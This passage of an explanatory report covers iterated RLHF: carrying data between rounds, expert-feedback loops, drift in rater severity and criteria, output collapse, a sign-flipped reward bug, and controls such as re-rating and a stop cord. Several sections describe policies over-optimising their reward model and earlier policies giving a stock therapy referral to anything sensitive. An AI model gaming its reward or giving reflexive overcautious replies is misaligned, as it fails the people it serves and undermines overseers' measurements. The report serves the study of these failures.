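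This is stronger evidence for fresh comparisons than the summarising result, because the two runs had the same settings and the same amount of data. But it covers only helpfulness as judged by crowdworkers, not whether the weekly policies met a professional standard.

### What to carry from one round to the next

A developer starting a new round has to decide which old comparisons to keep and which version of the policy to train. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) compared the options in simulation. A 7-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human raters and judged answers to 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds. The policy had only 410 million parameters, which let the researchers repeat most set-ups eight times.

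Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and the gains flattened after three rounds. The first-round policy's quality score turned negative when its KL divergence passed about 200. Fourth-round policies that had restarted from the original fine-tuned model kept positive scores at similar divergences.

Keeping the comparisons from all four rounds worked best. Much of the advantage probably came from having more data, because a sample from all four rounds that was no larger than a single round's data did only slightly better than the latest round alone.

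Restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model in each round was the safest choice. Policies that continued from the previous round kept the damage from that round. They over-optimised again in the second round, and their average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from a blend of old and new policies gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover.

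The repeated version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* makes the opposite choices, continuing from the current policy and mixing in only 10% of older data. Wolf and colleagues' results are a reason to be careful with that recipe when the reward comes from human judgement. But their simulated rater's preferences stayed fixed. When a guideline changes, a developer who keeps every old comparison also keeps the ones that are now wrong.

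### Train, stop, ask an expert, update

The weekly loop needs a steady supply of crowdworkers, and clinicians are scarcer. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested whether a loop can work with far fewer expert judgements if the expert writes detailed criticism. A cheap judge model marks the policy's answers during training. When the answers start to get worse by the expert's standard, training stops, the expert criticises a fresh sample, and the researchers update the judge before training resumes.

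A stronger language model took the place of a human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 graded short stories written by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded plans that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for AI safety experiments. In each case, the weaker judge was based on the same model as the one being trained.

Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded answers. This raised the expert's score by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans. They took those gains as the maximum and measured what share of them each cheaper method recovered:

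| How the judge learned the expert's standard | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's grading prompt only | 8% | 39% |
| Rewritten rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert grades | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

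To write each rubric, the expert model compared its own grades of ten answers with the cheap judge's grades, then wrote instructions to bring the judge's grades closer to its own. In the story setting, the researchers generated 20 such rubrics and combined the three that best matched the expert. After every 50 training steps, they used 100 expert grades to check for a decline. Most of the expert's work went into these checks and into choosing between rubrics.

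The rubrics stopped improving after the first update. Once the policy had trained against one rubric, the rewritten rubric generally matched the expert less well on the new stories than the first rubric had on the original ones. The judge also gave nearly full marks to most stories, so the policy had little to learn from. For experiment plans, the rubrics did no better than the expert's plain grading prompt, so running the whole loop brought no benefit.

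Fine-tuning changed the judge's parameters instead of its instructions. The researchers trained the judge to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, and updated it at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps without waiting for a decline. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores, with as many examples as the largest fine-tuning run, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round. A judge trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both.

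A further test gives direct evidence of distribution shift. Ye and Benton took the story judges from successive rounds and trained a new policy from scratch against each. All the judges matched the expert about equally well on stories from early in training, but after several hundred steps, the judges from later rounds matched the expert better. The judges from the second and third updates recovered the full gain, while the judge trained only on the starting model's stories did not.

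It is less clear how well the loop would work with people. The expert model's repeated grades of one story varied by four or five points, but its standard was otherwise fixed, so the experiment did not test what happens when a grader's severity or criteria change, or when the field does. The expert's scores also defined success, so a fault that the expert liked would have counted as progress. The researchers ran each method only once or twice. Even the lightest fine-tuning runs began with 3,000 critiques. At ten minutes each, these would take clinicians 500 hours, not far short of the 632 hours that physicians spent on the whole ClinAlign project.

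### When raters grow stricter or more lenient

Most of the evidence about people changing their standards comes from examinations. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) uses *rater severity drift* to mean a change over time in how strictly someone marks. This drift is hard to observe because the work being marked changes too.

In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) studied a clinical skills exam at Keele University. They placed videos of student performances among the live candidates, so that some examiners saw a given video early in the session and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 early and 18.6 late. The performances were identical, so the examiners must have become stricter. The exam's scores as a whole showed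 no such trend, so the researchers would have missed the drift without the videos. Either something masked it in the overall scores, or it affected only the videos.

The direction of drift varies. Yeates and colleagues cite one clinical exam in which marks rose by 0.88% per station, or nearly 9% over ten stations, and another in which the last group of students scored 3.27% below the first. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) found that essay markers' severity moved towards the average over five periods.

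Scoring drift can have a tiny effect on final results. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that drift in a large school testing programme changed scores by less than one point, on scales spanning 432 to 582 points. But a developer looking for a small improvement between two rounds has less room for error.

Raters' standards may drift because the chatbot improves. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for marks out of ten, and found that the marks tended to drift as raters adjusted to the model's changing output. If answers improve by half a point while raters become half a point stricter, the average mark stays the same and the reward model learns that the new answers are no better than the old ones. Asking raters to compare two answers avoids this, because a rater who becomes equally strict about both still prefers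 the same one, but it doesn't help if the rater has started to care about different things.

Uto's model estimates drift for each rater separately. The chance of a high mark depends on the quality of the work minus the rater's severity at the time, and severity follows a simple rule:

severity this period = severity last period + a random change

The typical size of the change differs between raters, so the model can distinguish a rater whose standard is steady from one whose standard drifts. But the periods must have something in common. If all the raters grow stricter together and every answer is new, it is impossible to tell from the marks alone whether the raters or the answers changed.

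### Criteria that change as people read

Raters also revise what they are looking for. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this *criteria drift*. In its study, nine software practitioners graded a language model's output on a simple task, extracting well-known names from tweets, while a tool turned their criteria into automatic checks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria.

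Two participants at first failed any output with an extracted item that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. One of them also marked some outputs as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. The sessions lasted about an hour at most, and the participants were inventing criteria rather than applying a profession's. Still, the article argues that more time would not have settled the criteria, because people adapt them to the model's outputs.

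*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar changes among domain experts, lay users and language models, but questions whether they are genuine revisions or just reactions to the particular outputs shown. For a professional standard, the direction of the change is a useful clue. A clinician who adds a criterion after seeing a new kind of dangerous answer has learned something about the model, while one who starts accepting three warning symptoms out of five, because hardly any answer lists all five, has lowered the standard to fit the model's answers.

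### Answers that grow more alike

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's answers less varied. In the earlier example with two answers, a policy trained at β = 0.5 wrote answer A 55% of the time, so about half of sampled pairs would contain both A and B. At β = 0.1 it wrote A 99.9% of the time, and about one pair in 500 would contain both. Raters comparing that policy's answers would almost never see B, so their feedback could do little to bring it back if the profession later came to favour it.

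Bai and colleagues' early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers trace this to how they collected harm judgements. Crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and picked the *more* harmful of two replies, so the policies could learn from the data what to avoid, but not how to reply thoughtfully. A stock referral was safe, easy to learn and hard to improve on. Training on a larger share of ordinary requests partly solved the problem. The team also showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the comparisons varied.

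A better reward does not necessarily keep a model's outputs varied. When Ye and Benton trained policies directly on the expert's own scores, the policies eventually collapsed into a narrow range of outputs, and the researchers had to stop the runs by hand. They used no KL penalty for the story model, which may have made the collapse worse. Developers can spot the problem early by recording how often raters call two answers practically the same.

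### A run that aimed for the worst text

Repeated feedback works only if the system applies raters' judgements in the right direction. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' runs, the model was supposed to continue stories in a positive tone, and raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A code reorganisation introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy received the most reward for the text that raters liked least.

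A bug reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, and the combination kept the model close to natural language. Reversing the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish. The model soon wrote fluent, sexually explicit text however the story began. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only when training had finished.

The raters had done nothing wrong. They honestly identified the worst text, and more accurate ratings would only have given training a clearer target. Checks on rater agreement or attention would not have found a problem either.

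### Controls over time

In every round, developers can check the raters against a small set of *fixed reference items*, old answers with agreed marks, as Keele did with its videos. For the US national school tests, NCES, the federal agency for education statistics, had teams of markers score a calibration set after any break longer than fifteen minutes. As a chatbot's style changes, raters can start to recognise the old reference answers, so developers need to replace some of them. Forum AI has a similar problem with its test questions. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, it aims to keep 65% of them fixed from one cycle to the next and refresh the rest as the field changes.

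*Re-rating old outputs* measures how far the raters' standard has moved. NCES's *NAEP Scoring* describes how a computer mixes in responses from an earlier test for current markers to score again. NCES says the new scores should agree with the old ones about as closely as two markers agreed with each other in the earlier year. In the opening example, the clinicians could mark January's answers again in June without seeing the old verdicts. If only 50% now pass, down from 60% in January, the clinicians have become stricter, and the model has improved by about fifteen points rather than five.

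If a developer re-marks only old answers that passed in January, the pass rate will fall in June even if the raters' standards have not changed, because some of those answers passed by luck. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that common statistics on re-marked work can mislead, and that reweighting the sample only partly fixes them. High agreement among June's raters would not show that their standards have held steady, since they may all have become stricter. Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* explains that agreement cannot establish how much error there is or of what type.

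*Dated criteria* help developers tell a change in the rules from a change in the raters. Each label should record its date, the rubric version, the rater and the policy that wrote the answer. Agreement figures for the US writing tests differed significantly between 2002 and 2007. NCES attributes this mainly to a change in procedure, since markers often discussed difficult responses together in 2002 but always scored alone in 2007. The difference could have been mistaken for a change in the markers themselves. When a guideline is revised, dated labels also let a developer relabel only the comparisons it affects.

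Finally, someone has to be able to halt the run. Ziegler and colleagues suggest letting any rater stop training, modeled on Toyota's Andon cord, which assembly-line workers can pull when something is wrong. A rater who saw page after page of explicit text would have known within minutes that the run had failed. The power to stop training would also help with less obvious faults, provided that the developer has to investigate before restarting. OpenAI's expert testers sensed that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, but they had no such power.
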